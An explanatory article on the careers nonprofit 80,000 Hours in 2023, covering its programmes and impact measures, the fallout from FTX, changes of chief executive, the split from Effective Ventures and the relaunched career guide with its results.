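# 80,000 Hours' review of 2023: new career guide, AI focus and leadership change

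## What 80,000 Hours is and how it reported on 2023

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free careers advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and could find no careers advice that compared jobs by how much they helped other people. According to the 80,000 Hours website, they gave a lecture on their early ideas that February, several listeners changed their career plans, and some asked them to start an organisation. It began as a part-time project and hired a full-time team in 2012. The wiki of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says it was called High Impact Careers for its first year or so.

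The organisation has never published a separate review of 2023. It set out plans for the year in March 2023, said in spring 2024 that it was working on an annual review, and eventually covered the year in "80,000 Hours review: 2023 to mid-2025", published in September 2025. Readers have to piece together how 2023 went from those documents and the announcements in between.

### Programmes, audience and method

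Four programmes made up most of 80,000 Hours' work in 2023, and a marketing team worked to bring people to them. The website holds a career guide, profiles of global problems and reviews of career paths. The podcast consists mainly of long interviews with people who work on those problems. The job board is a hand-picked list of vacancies. Some of the jobs do good directly, while others build career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and character that help a person in later work. In advising, also called the one-on-one service, an adviser talks through a person's doubts about their plans on a call and may introduce them to specialists. *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2023) reports that by December 2023 the podcast had reached more than a million hours of listening since it began, the job board had sent 1.5 million clicks to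 job adverts, and advisers had held calls with over 4,800 people.

Headhunting was a smaller service, aimed at employers. Staff gave hiring managers lists of suitable candidates and left them to pitch the roles and assess the candidates. 80,000 Hours had run the service from 2018 to January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective and the team thought it had too many programmes for its size. It brought the service back in 2023 and later renamed it sourcing, but was calling it headhunting again by its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025.

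80,000 Hours aims mostly at English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45, and some of its services, especially advising, are for unusually ambitious and able people. In its strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) explains that a small share of people account for much of the good that careers do in the most important fields, and that younger people are more willing to change course.

To decide what to recommend, the organisation first ranks problems by their importance, tractability (how much difference extra work would make) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). It then compares careers by the impact of the role, the career capital it builds, how supportive the conditions are, and personal fit. In its early years, this reasoning led it to strongly emphasise earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. From about 2015 it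 moved towards research, advocacy and policy work. In 2023 it gave much of its attention to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI had topped its list of problems since 2016, but it turned its proactive effort to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, only in 2025.

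80,000 Hours measures its work by engagement hours and plan changes. Engagement hours are its estimate of the time people spend with its content, excluding advising and the job board. A plan change is a major career decision, such as taking a particular job or going to graduate school, that a person says they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. It had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022 and guessed that the true number was nearer 2,000, since it hears about only a fraction. Engagement hours can be counted quickly, but they are an indirect measure of the good 80,000 Hours does. Plan changes are a more direct measure, but they depend on people's own accounts of what they would otherwise have done. 80,000 Hours also estimates that plan changes come one to four years after first contact, so those made in 2023 are largely the result of earlier work.

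### Effective altruism and Effective Ventures

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and follow the most effective ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of the movement but doesn't write mainly for its members. One of the organisation's leaders estimated in 2023 that the website was trying to reach about 100,000 people, around ten times the size of the EA community. Still, 58% of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in EA, a higher share than for any other factor. This is good evidence that 80,000 Hours is influential within the movement, but the survey only covers people who joined, so it can't be used to judge how the advice affected other readers.

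The ties were also legal and financial. In 2023 80,000 Hours was a project of Effective Ventures (EV), two linked charities, one in Britain and one in the United States. According to 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, EV also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The trustees of the British charity, EV UK, held final authority and left daily business to a chief executive and the director of each project. 80,000 Hours spun out of EV into its own legal entities on 1 April 2025. 80,000 Hours' largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which had agreed to cover 80% of the general budget for the nine months from October 2023.

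### The reviews

80,000 Hours used to report on itself often and at length. Its *Organisational reviews* archive goes back to 2012, and some of the early entries include business plans, finance reports and a review of performance by the trustees. It published an annual review every December from 2016 to 2019 and another in November 2020. The next review, which covered both 2021 and 2022, came out more than two years later, in March 2023.

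A reader, Vaidehi Agarwalla, asked about that gap on the EA Forum, where 80000_Hours (2023), the organisation's own account, had posted a summary titled *80,000 Hours two-year review*. Brenton Mayer, then interim chief executive, replied that the reviews "just take a really long time" and that combining two years in one document had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. He said that, before appendices, the 2019 review was 109 pages long, the 2020 review 42, and the combined review of 2021 and 2022 14. In 2021 the staff had done only a small internal review, and they had not been raising money that year. Mayer regretted that 80,000 Hours had not announced at the time that it was skipping the public review. He did not know whether later reviews would cover one year or two, but said annual reviews would take much less time if they stayed as short as the new one.

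Much of that cost came from measuring impact. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, went back to some of the people behind the most valuable plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Several credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's effect on the tracked plan changes by a factor of two. The organisation then spent about one person-year building two stricter systems.

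One system uses fixed criteria. It counts a person if they took a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met those criteria. The other system examines the most valuable cases in depth and scores them in a unit called the DIPY, short for "discounted, impact-adjusted peak year". Mayer, who had run impact evaluation until late 2022, thought the DIPY was the closest thing to a single measure of success he had found, but he would not rely on it. The scores lag by years and take hundreds of hours to produce. They also depend on case studies that 80,000 Hours cannot publish, and on judgement calls where raters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

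He added that few people used the results, because donors and prospective staff either gave the organisation's cost-effectiveness analyses little weight or preferred to examine the underlying material and reach their own view. Shortening the public review to 14 pages may have mattered little to large donors with access to that material, but it mattered more to ordinary readers, who have no such access.

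At the end of 2023, 80,000 Hours still planned to review the year. On 19 December Niel Bowerman, who was soon to become chief executive, told a forum commenter who had asked about the year's figures that the staff had not yet done a full annual review and that the data were incomplete. Another commenter in the same discussion was told that work on the review would take place in spring 2024 and might provide more detail on impact. No review came out in 2024, but in March 80,000 Hours updated the figures on its donations page to cover the whole of 2023. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), which the charity had to file by law, also includes a paragraph on 80,000 Hours' aims and early results for the year.

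80,000 Hours published the review in September 2025. It said it was not raising money and had considered publishing nothing. It settled on a "minimal version" that would look back over events, leave out opinionated reflections and future plans, and draw largely on material it had already written for other purposes. It also warned that the result was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", because problems are harder to write about clearly and because the programme updates dealt mainly with 2025, which was going relatively well.

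The review covers 2023 mostly in a column of figures, with short passages on the change of chief executive, the career guide and the return of headhunting. Some of the figures for earlier years differ from those in previous reviews because 80,000 Hours had changed how it tracked them, and it had dropped some measures. 80,000 Hours wrote that the long run of interim leaders had made ambitious planning harder, and that its paid advertising was not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. But the review gives no considered account of what went wrong in 2023. Nor does the page where the organisation used to list its mistakes, review by review. It stopped maintaining that page in early 2023 and now refers readers to the reviews.

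Since then 80,000 Hours has said that it will publish shorter updates every six months. In September 2026 its archive held one, for the second half of 2025. It has a few pages of staff numbers, new hires and notes on each programme, some of which cover targets. For example, the job board team missed its goal for clicks in the last quarter after prioritising other work.

### The plans for 2023

The March 2023 review is the fullest statement of what the organisation meant to do that year. It came four months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours had presented as a model of earning to give. 80,000 Hours made improving its advice a key focus for 2023 and hoped to hire a senior researcher to help. The director of the web team also took on the question of what counts as a "house view" of 80,000 Hours rather than the opinion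 of an article's author, because the growing staff held more varied opinions.

The web team's priorities for the year were to do more research, make a batch of quick improvements to key articles, and "consider" updating the career guide, which it had stopped maintaining in 2019. There was a case for committing to the update. More than a quarter of the people who had discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and met the criteria for a plan change named the old guide as an influence, although its pages by then carried notices that it was out of date. Arden Koehler of the web team wrote on the forum that she and her colleagues were no longer sure they had been right to drop it.

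80,000 Hours also planned to expand its four main programmes, relaunch headhunting and try a scripted podcast with a different host. It wanted a much larger team too, but the summaries on its website and on the EA Forum give different numbers.

| | Website summary | Forum summary |
|---|---|---|
| Planned growth of the team in 2023 | about 50% (12 people) | about 45% (11 people) |
| Type of budget, marketing excluded | baseline | provisional, for expansion |
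| Budget for 2023 | $8.8 million | $10 million (at first $12 million) |
| Budget for 2024 | $13.7 million | $15.5 million (at first $17 million) |

The hiring figures are close. The core team had the equivalent of 25 full-time staff at the end of 2022, so 12 more people would be growth of 48% and 11 more would be 44%. The budgets differ more, presumably in part because they are labelled differently. 80,000 Hours wrote that it was keen to raise money above its baseline, and an expansion budget would be what it spent if donors gave that money. Even so, the larger budget goes with the smaller number of hires, which is odd if both belong to one plan. The figures may date from different times, since the organisation cut its forum budgets on 29 March, three weeks after posting them.

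Either version meant growing the team by nearly half within a year, after it had grown 78% over the previous two. The staff did not expect each new person to add as much as the last. Mayer wrote in March 2023 that they thought cost-effectiveness per staff member had already fallen since 2020, though they were not sure by how much.

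## The FTX collapse, the new chief executive and the separation from Effective Ventures

### The endorsement of Sam Bankman-Fried

80,000 Hours' link to Bankman-Fried began a decade before FTX failed. In 2012, according to Fortune (2022), William MacAskill had lunch with him and pitched the idea of earning to give. Bankman-Fried was then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, undecided about what to do after graduating, and MacAskill had just given a talk on some of the ideas behind 80,000 Hours. *Sam Bankman-Fried*, a profile on the 80,000 Hours website, says he reasoned that he might do more good by funding several people who were better qualified than he was than by trying to do the work himself. People he met through effective altruism told him about Jane Street Capital, a Wall Street trading firm, where he took an internship and then a job. By his own account,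 he gave away about half his salary.

Sam Bankman-Fried had followed 80,000 Hours' advice and was also an example of it, and by 2022 he was one of the richest people to have taken it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed him that February and released the episode in April. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. On 1 December Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the episode, and 80,000 Hours (2022) linked the episode to Wiblin's later clarifications about risk aversion and weaknesses in how the two men had discussed it.

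80,000 Hours removed most references to Bankman-Fried from its site but kept the profile and the podcast page for the public record, with notes about the collapse. It also took down links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, according to an update to its *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). In early 2023, it listed its promotion of him among its mistakes, as something "we deeply regret and feel humbled by", and said it had changed how it vetted such stories. Mayer wrote in February that he had found the media reports "jarring and disorienting".

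That account leaves open whether 80,000 Hours could have known better at the time. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of EV US in 2023, alleges in Kagan (2024), *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, that some EA leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person, though she doesn't name them or mention 80,000 Hours. One commenter on her post argued that rumours about Bankman-Fried would have been a poor reason for 80,000 Hours to keep him off its site, because crime is fairly common among very rich donors and listening to gossip does little to screen it out. Another objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for former colleagues' accounts of specific acts of serious dishonesty they had seen.

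The disagreement matters because vetting was part of 80,000 Hours' remedy. If former colleagues would have shared what they knew with anyone who asked, a few phone calls might have kept Bankman-Fried off the site. Vetting would have been much less likely to uncover the fraud itself. EV tightened its checks on donors after the collapse, but in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Zachary Robinson (2024), who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, doubts that even the new checks would have exposed FTX. Robinson thinks that would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. A careers website can't audit the companies of the people it profiles, so it is safer to be slower to present any living billionaire as a model.

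### The changes to the advice

80,000 Hours published a list in May 2023 of the changes it had made to its advice since FTX collapsed. Benjamin Todd, Cody Fenwick and Arden Koehler made the changes, with input from other staff. In the article on earning to give, they used Bankman-Fried as a negative example, added more about the risks of harm and corruption, and expressed more scepticism about people who set out to make enormous sums, though they did not rule that path out. They also added a discussion of governance and accountability for influential people to an article on leverage, which means multiplying one's influence through money, position or other people's work.

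80,000 Hours also changed its advice on risk, telling readers that they should generally limit the downsides first, for themselves and for the world, and only then look for large gains. It added a lot of material on how people accidentally do harm, expanded its case against taking harmful jobs, and put more weight on character and on respecting a range of values. It told readers not to do things that seem very wrong by ordinary moral standards, even if they think doing so serves the greater good.

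Many of the other edits changed the site's tone. Where it was easy, the three editors toned down the language of maximising. The site had urged readers to do the most good, and they wrote instead of doing "more good", or of doing good as one important goal among several. 80,000 Hours made this change because it thought Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace "naive maximising", or pursuing a single target while disregarding important moral norms, had plausibly contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. Its staff did not fully agree on the details. 80,000 Hours still held that helping more individuals is better than helping fewer, but it was trying to discourage readers from applying that principle recklessly.

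Two of the changes had less to do with ethics. 80,000 Hours slightly reduced its emphasis on getting involved in the EA community because the community's historical impact now looked "murkier". It also moved founding a new project out of its top tier of career paths, partly because less money was available after FTX and partly because so many new projects had started that another was probably less valuable.

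80,000 Hours said it stood by "the vast majority" of its advice and that the edits were only a small part of the response needed. The edits dealt almost entirely with how individuals should think and behave because, it said, the site mainly advises individuals. It wrote in a footnote that EA organisations needed better governance, including fewer conflicts of interest. The second edition of the career guide, later in the year, also put more emphasis on avoiding harm.

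### Three changes of chief executive

The first change of leader was unrelated to FTX. Todd had run 80,000 Hours for ten years and told readers in May 2022 that he had become less excited about overseeing several parts of its day-to-day work. He and his colleagues asked the board to look into the matter, and it recommended Howie Lempel, then chief of staff, as his successor. According to 80,000 Hours, Todd became president, a role with no set responsibilities, and hoped to write and advise on strategy, and neither man expected a major change of direction.

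Lempel ran the organisation for about six months. In mid-November 2022, within days of the bankruptcy, he took leave to become interim chief executive of EV UK. Neither EV charity had had a chief executive before. Project heads reported directly to the boards, which had to do executives' work after the collapse. Because the projects were not separate legal entities, any claim over FTX money would be made against the charities that housed them all. Cotton-Barratt and rebecca (2023), in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, give this as the reason EV began to coordinate the projects' legal, financial and communications strategies much more closely. They did not announce Lempel's appointment until 30 January 2023, and they called the delay a mistake.

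Mayer, until then director of internal systems, became interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours in December 2022. EV described Lempel's new job as temporary but couldn't say when it would end, and 80,000 Hours had little reason to look for a permanent leader while it still expected him back. In October 2023, Lempel (2023) said in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* that he would not return and would join Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours then began a formal search. It advertised the post in November and said that it would more likely than not go to someone already on the staff.

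Wiblin sat on the selection committee with MacAskill, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Simran Dhaliwal and Max Daniel. They considered three internal candidates, dozens of people whom others had suggested and dozens more who had applied. According to Wiblin, in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, the committee scored the leading candidates on:

- good judgement
- inspiringness
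- social skills
- making good use of people
- industriousness and drive
- adaptability and resilience
- commitment to the mission
- deep understanding of the organisation

The scores drew on staff surveys, take-home work tests, the directors' accounts of the organisation's situation, and each candidate's assessment of their own biggest successes and mistakes. The committee also consulted Todd, Lempel and Michelle Hutchinson, who directed the advising programme.

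The committee chose Bowerman, who already worked at 80,000 Hours, and the boards of both EV charities approved the choice in January 2024. Wiblin wrote that Bowerman had been candid about his weaknesses and impressed the committee with his use of evidence in difficult strategic decisions. Mayer expected to stay on as chief operations officer. The process was thorough for an organisation of a few dozen people, but it tended to favour insiders. At least one of the eight criteria, deep understanding of the organisation, was much easier for existing staff to meet, and Wiblin was helping to choose the head of his own organisation. He and MacAskill had also both been close to the endorsement of Bankman-Fried, since Wiblin had interviewed him and MacAskill had first suggested earning to give to him.

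Four people had led 80,000 Hours within 20 months. The organisation later wrote that the interim period had created uncertainty and made long-term planning harder, and that it had enough stability to develop its strategic focus only under Bowerman. In December 2023 it asked donors to cover its costs only until the middle of 2024, so that the next chief executive could help to plan further ahead. Lending Lempel to EV had some benefit. A former colleague of his at 80,000 Hours, who still worked for one of EV's projects, thanked him for letting staff get on with their jobs without worrying much about the parent organisation.

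### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported itself to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. It told the Commission that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates, and that two of its trustees had ties to FTX. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which the foundation had created. On 2 December the trustees told the Commission that they had excluded both men from decisions about the bankruptcy. On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation in which it can compel people to hand over documents.

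The Charity Commission's inquiry examined whether Effective Ventures' assets were at risk, whether the trustees were protecting them, and how well the trustees ran the charity, especially how they dealt with funders and handled conflicts of interest. In February 2023 the trustees sent the Commission a second report, about a historic safeguarding incident involving a person who later joined the board. According to the Commission, the trustees investigated the incident themselves and found no wider pattern of such incidents in the charity.

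On the first question, the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published on 22 May, concludes that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly". They had set the FTX money apart and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who need to deal with money they suspect may be the proceeds of crime.

The Commission was more critical of the charity's governance. Because two trustees also had roles with FTX's charities, it was not always clear who they were acting for. EV UK's governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but the charity gave trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on recognising or reporting them. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts. The charity also failed to follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew,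 and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission wrote that the lack of a formal process for conflicts had exposed the charity to risk, but it found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over FTX money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. Beckstead and MacAskill resigned as trustees during the inquiry.

In its response on the day, Effective Ventures (2024) said the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing", quoted the praise for its trustees and left out the specific criticisms. The claim is fair, since the Charity Commission (2024) announced that it had found no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees. But the Commission also described weak controls, which a charity can have without anyone misbehaving.

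Robinson gives a franker account of EV's problems. EV had grown to about a dozen projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million, but its systems still suited a much smaller organisation. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, who had just started. That year, some projects spent against grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, which used up funds that EV had not committed to them. Robinson stresses that EV itself initiated the reforms that the Commission mentions.

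EV also hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at EV, including the leaders of its projects, had known of the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. EV published only the main conclusion, citing legal privilege and the confidentiality of the people interviewed.

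Kagan considers this too narrow and wants an external investigation, with public results, into the mistakes EA leaders made over FTX. Robinson doubts that it would work, because people with something new to say would probably speak only if the findings were vague and anonymous, and vague findings would not restore trust. Those conditions would probably make the account incomplete, but they are a weaker argument against producing one at all. Without one, the public cannot judge how much anyone at EV or its projects, including 80,000 Hours, had heard about Bankman-Fried's character before 2022.

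### The settlement with the FTX estate

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate, meaning the people who manage what is left, can try to recover money the company gave away beforehand. On 14 November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a deal under which EV US would hand over more than $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). In December, EV announced that its two charities had together paid the estate $26,786,503 in settlements, which it described as everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

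The Commission's report gives a far smaller figure for the charity's repayment, $4,246,503.16. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote on the EA Forum that the report seemed "directly in conflict" with EV's announcement. He guessed, and a reply confirmed, that the Commission had counted only the British charity's repayment, because it regulates only that charity, while EV had announced the total for both. Subtracting the British payment from the joint total leaves $22,540,000, which matches the $22.54 million that a commenter who had read the American court papers gave as the US charity's share.

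The same commenter pointed out that EV US had received about $2.7 million more from sources linked to FTX in 2018 and 2019, and that the estate had in effect given up its claim to this money in return for all of the 2022 funds.

The direct cost to 80,000 Hours appears to have been small. EV said that the money came either from the original FTX donations or from funds allocated with the original donor's support, and that its projects would not have to contribute anything more. The commenter's list of the projects the American money had been meant for includes the Centre for Effective Altruism, Longview Philanthropy and a few others, but not 80,000 Hours. The list doesn't cover the British settlement.

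### Leaving Effective Ventures

The greater drawback of belonging to EV was exposure to other projects' troubles. In late 2022 EV required staff, including those at 80,000 Hours, to get central approval before saying anything in public about FTX. From February 2023 they needed approval only to discuss EV's relationship with FTX or its legal structure. Robinson thinks the policy damaged trust in the movement, but is unsure whether it was a mistake, since lawyers had warned that a careless statement by one project could be used in a lawsuit against them all.

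80,000 Hours had considered leaving Effective Ventures at various points over the previous three years. In May 2023 it investigated whether the time was right, and in December it announced that it would leave and set up its own legal structure. It said it wanted governance that matched its work, operations systems that suited its staff, and less dependence on other organisations whose problems could harm it financially, legally or reputationally.

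By then, EV considered its dispute with the FTX estate resolved and had therefore decided to separate from all its projects, most of which wanted to leave. Robinson adds that the projects differed too much in their appetite for risk to share one set of policies, and that EV's trustees, though they gave more time than most charity trustees do, had too many projects to give each one enough. The main drawback was that every project would have to run its own operations, which would be harder for small teams than for one the size of 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures UK expected to wind down eventually, "in 2025 or beyond", according to its *Trustees' Report* (2024), which covers the year to June 2024.

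The separation took almost 16 months and was complete on 1 April 2025. 80,000 Hours is now two British organisations. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit, runs the website, podcast, job board, advising and operations. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours (2025) told users that its services would not change, and listed the members of the two boards:

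| Board | Member | Position when the boards were announced |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Konstantin Sietzy | Deputy director of talent and operations, UK AI Security Institute |
| Limited | Alex Lawsen | Senior program associate, Open Philanthropy; former 80,000 Hours advising manager |
| Limited | Joshua Rosenberg | Chief executive, Forecasting Research Institute |
| Limited | Emma Abele | Former chief executive of METR, which evaluates AI models |
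| Both | Anna Weldon | Chief operating officer, Centre for Effective Altruism; former EV board member |
| Foundation | Katie Hearsum (chair) | Chief operating officer, Longview Philanthropy |
| Foundation | Susan Shi | General counsel at EV, about to join the Centre for Effective Altruism |

80,000 Hours now has a board that oversees no other project, and a lawsuit against another former EV project should no longer threaten its money. But it is not fully independent of the people around EV. All three of the foundation's trustees came from EV or from organisations EV had housed, and one of the company's five directors worked for 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Experience of the field is useful on a board, but these ties make conflicts of interest more likely. The Commission had criticised EV UK for having no formal process to identify such conflicts, so the new boards need clear rules on when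 a member should step aside.

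## The 2023 career guide and the year's results

### Why the guide returned

In 2023 80,000 Hours brought back the career guide it had stopped maintaining in 2019. Todd's original guide was the core of the website from 2016 and a self-published book. Its replacement, the "key ideas" series, had a more serious tone and concentrated on impact. According to Hilton (2023), in *Announcing the new 80,000 Hours Career Guide, by Benjamin Todd*, the staff expected the switch to reduce the time people spent on the site but to appeal more to readers likely to change careers. That time fell further than expected, and their user survey suggested that people who changed careers were more likely than others to have used the old guide.

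An article on Covid-19 went viral in 2020. In March 2023, 80,000 Hours staff told forum readers that the resulting surge in traffic had hidden the fall until the surge ended.

The survey doesn't prove that the guide changed anyone's career, since people who are already thinking of a change have more reason to read a long guide. Vaidehi Agarwalla, the reader who had asked about the missing reviews, suggested the guide was useful because it taught ways of comparing options, which readers could use whatever their views. A staff member agreed and added that the guide was also more readable.

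80,000 Hours put the new version on its website in May 2023 and asked for comments before promoting it. It formally launched the guide on 4 September, with a printed book, an ebook, an audiobook and a podcast series. It kept the key ideas articles and renamed them the "advanced series". 80,000 Hours wrote the guide mainly for people aged 18 to 24, most of whom would know little about effective altruism.

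### The new advice

The largest change was to the advice on career capital. In the 2017 version, 80,000 Hours told readers to focus on "transferable" career capital, which is useful in almost any field, and recommended consulting as one way to get it. The organisation had known for years that this advice was out of date, and in its annual review for 2018 it listed the failure to update its writing on career capital as one of that year's mistakes.

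The worry was that readers would neglect the specialised experience that some of the most valuable jobs require, such as work in an AI lab or the study of synthetic biology. 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* sums up the new advice as "get good at something useful". 80,000 Hours advises readers to choose a valuable skill that suits them, look for jobs or courses where they can practise it, and make specific back-up plans. It reasons that people have more impact when they are good at their work, that reaching peak ability can take years, and that credentials and connections come more easily to people who already have something to offer.

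Suppose a biology graduate wants to help prevent pandemics and has two job offers, one from a management consultancy and one from a synthetic biology laboratory. Under the 2017 advice, the consultancy looks better. The graduate would learn to analyse problems and manage projects, have an employer on their CV that helps them get later jobs, and still be able to move into pandemic work two years later. Under the 2023 advice, the graduate first asks which useful skill they could become very good at. If they did well in the laboratory at university, they should probably take the laboratory job, since the consultancy wouldn't teach them to do research. They should also name a fallback, such as science policy, in case the research goes badly. If they disliked laboratory work and were unusually good at organising people, they might still choose the consultancy, because 80,000 Hours thinks consulting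 remains the best route for some.

The new advice has a drawback for the many 18-year-olds who can't yet tell which problem they will want to work on or what they will be good at. Transferable skills protect them if they guess wrong. 80,000 Hours partly makes up for this with a much longer chapter on personal fit and exploring options, and it still prefers the more transferable choice when all else is equal. But someone who specialises early can be left with few options if demand for their skill collapses, so the guide's new section on which skills are likely to be automated is useful.

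80,000 Hours also expanded the chapter on planning and published a template to go with it. Readers start with a long-term vision, which can be vague, and work backwards to their next steps. They also work forwards from their current opportunities. The guide now includes character in career capital, so it advises readers to consider how a job will shape their virtues as well as their CV. This fits with the stronger warnings about doing harm that 80,000 Hours had added to its advice after FTX collapsed. Other new sections argue for careers in government and policy, building organisations, and building communities.

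80,000 Hours also became more open about its focus on existential risk. The old printed book, unlike the website, contained nothing about which global problems the organisation considered most pressing. A new chapter explains how its views developed and why it now concentrates on existential risks. The organisation's best guess is that extra work on these risks does more good than extra work elsewhere, because of their effect on future generations. Including the chapter is fairer to readers, who could previously have followed the book's general advice without learning which problems its publisher hoped they would work on. The guide still discusses global health and animal welfare. Hilton also told readers not to defer too much, since the staff are rarely more than about 70% confident in their answers.

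### The Penguin edition

In 2024 80,000 Hours decided to publish the guide with Penguin Random House. Todd spent most of a year revising it, and it came out in the United States on 26 May 2026 and in Britain two days later. According to *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella, 2026), the structure stayed much the same, but the revision added material on AI, a chapter on making career decisions, and more for people in mid-career. The staff thought an entirely new book about careers in the age of AI might have been more popular, but it would have taken about four times as long. The self-published book had reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped to reach about 200,000 within two years.

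Early reviews were favourable. Publishers Weekly called *80,000 Hours* "deeply researched" and found Todd's use of data against conventional wisdom convincing. An economist who reviewed the book on Marginal Revolution (2026) thought most of its advice was good "even for the purely selfish". He particularly liked its warning against armchair theorising and its "ladder" of tests, in which readers start with a few hours of reading and conversation and commit to a degree or a long placement only after smaller steps have gone well.

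Penguin calls *80,000 Hours* an "instant Sunday Times bestseller" on the book's page. Bella had asked supporters to order early because most bestseller lists count advance orders as first-week sales, so the label partly reflects the enthusiasm of people who already knew the organisation. 80,000 Hours itself chose the many endorsements in *We've Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch*. One is from Max Farrens, general manager of the Dwarkesh Podcast, who was heading for a conventional career at a large technology company until the guide and some advising calls persuaded him otherwise. His account is usefully specific, but even he can't say how much of the change came from the guide and how much from the calls.

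### The guide's effect on traffic

80,000 Hours cites two figures as evidence of the guide's success in 2023. New newsletter signups more than tripled, rising 212% from the month before launch to the month after. Total weekly engagement time on the site rose by about 30%.

The two sources give different periods for the second figure. In September 2023, Hilton described it as the increase since the soft launch in May, about four months earlier, but in its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours described it as the increase in the first six months after launch. Both could be true if engagement rose early and then stayed level, or someone may have reused the earlier figure with the wrong period.

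Neither comparison isolates the guide's effect. The September launch brought publicity, and people could get a free printed copy by joining the newsletter, so some new subscribers may have signed up only for the book. 80,000 Hours was also advertising heavily. Bowerman wrote in December 2023 that changes in marketing spending appeared to be the best predictor of changes in web engagement over the previous couple of years. He added that spending in 2023 was not dramatically higher than in 2022, which makes it more plausible that the guide made a difference. Randomly assigning visitors to see the old or new material would have given a much clearer answer, and 80,000 Hours had already run tests of this kind on its signup prompts.

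### Costs and outputs in 2023

The September 2025 review gives these figures for the two years:

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 33.96 | +41% |
| Costs | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | +36% |
| Total engagement hours | 445,955 | 531,374 | +19% |
| Website engagement hours | 119,649 | 153,164 | +28% |
| Podcast listening hours | 275,194 | 306,205 | +11% |
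| Newsletter subscribers at end of year | 279,037 | 428,532 | +54% |
| Applications for advising | 5,663 | 7,949 | +40% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | +6% |
| Clicks on job board vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | +81% |

The staff figures measure labour over the whole year and include 80,000 Hours' share of EV's operations staff. People who joined late in 2022 therefore add to the growth shown for 2023, and the 41% can't be compared directly with the nearly 50% growth that 80,000 Hours had planned for its core team. 80,000 Hours said in December 2023 that it had underspent and expanded less than it intended.

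Dividing costs by total engagement hours gives $14.93 per hour in 2022 and $17.11 in 2023, a rise of 15%. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' forum summary did the same calculation and got $14.9 for 2022 and $18.0 for 2024. 80,000 Hours spent $2.43 million more in 2023 than in 2022 and gained about 85,000 engagement hours, so each extra hour cost roughly $28, more than the average for either year.

This is a poor measure of efficiency, however. The costs cover the whole organisation, but the hours leave out advising, the job board and most of the engagement that comes from paid marketing. They also leave out headhunting, for which staff carried out 98 searches in 2023 and sent employers 1,416 names. The ratio also counts an hour of casual listening the same as an hour spent by someone who goes on to change careers.

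Applications for advising rose by 40% but calls by only 6%, so there were 19 calls for every 100 applications in 2023, down from 25 the year before. Either 80,000 Hours had too few advisers for the extra demand, or many of the new applicants were less suitable. Bowerman said the team had made fewer calls than it hoped, partly because a manager had left.

### The argument over staff growth

In December 2023 80,000 Hours asked the public for $1.2 million, and forum readers questioned whether its growth was increasing its impact. GMcGowan wrote that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, but that job board clicks were the only key measure that had moved significantly. He asked whether the impact was delayed, whether the measures didn't capture it, or whether it wasn't growing with the staff.

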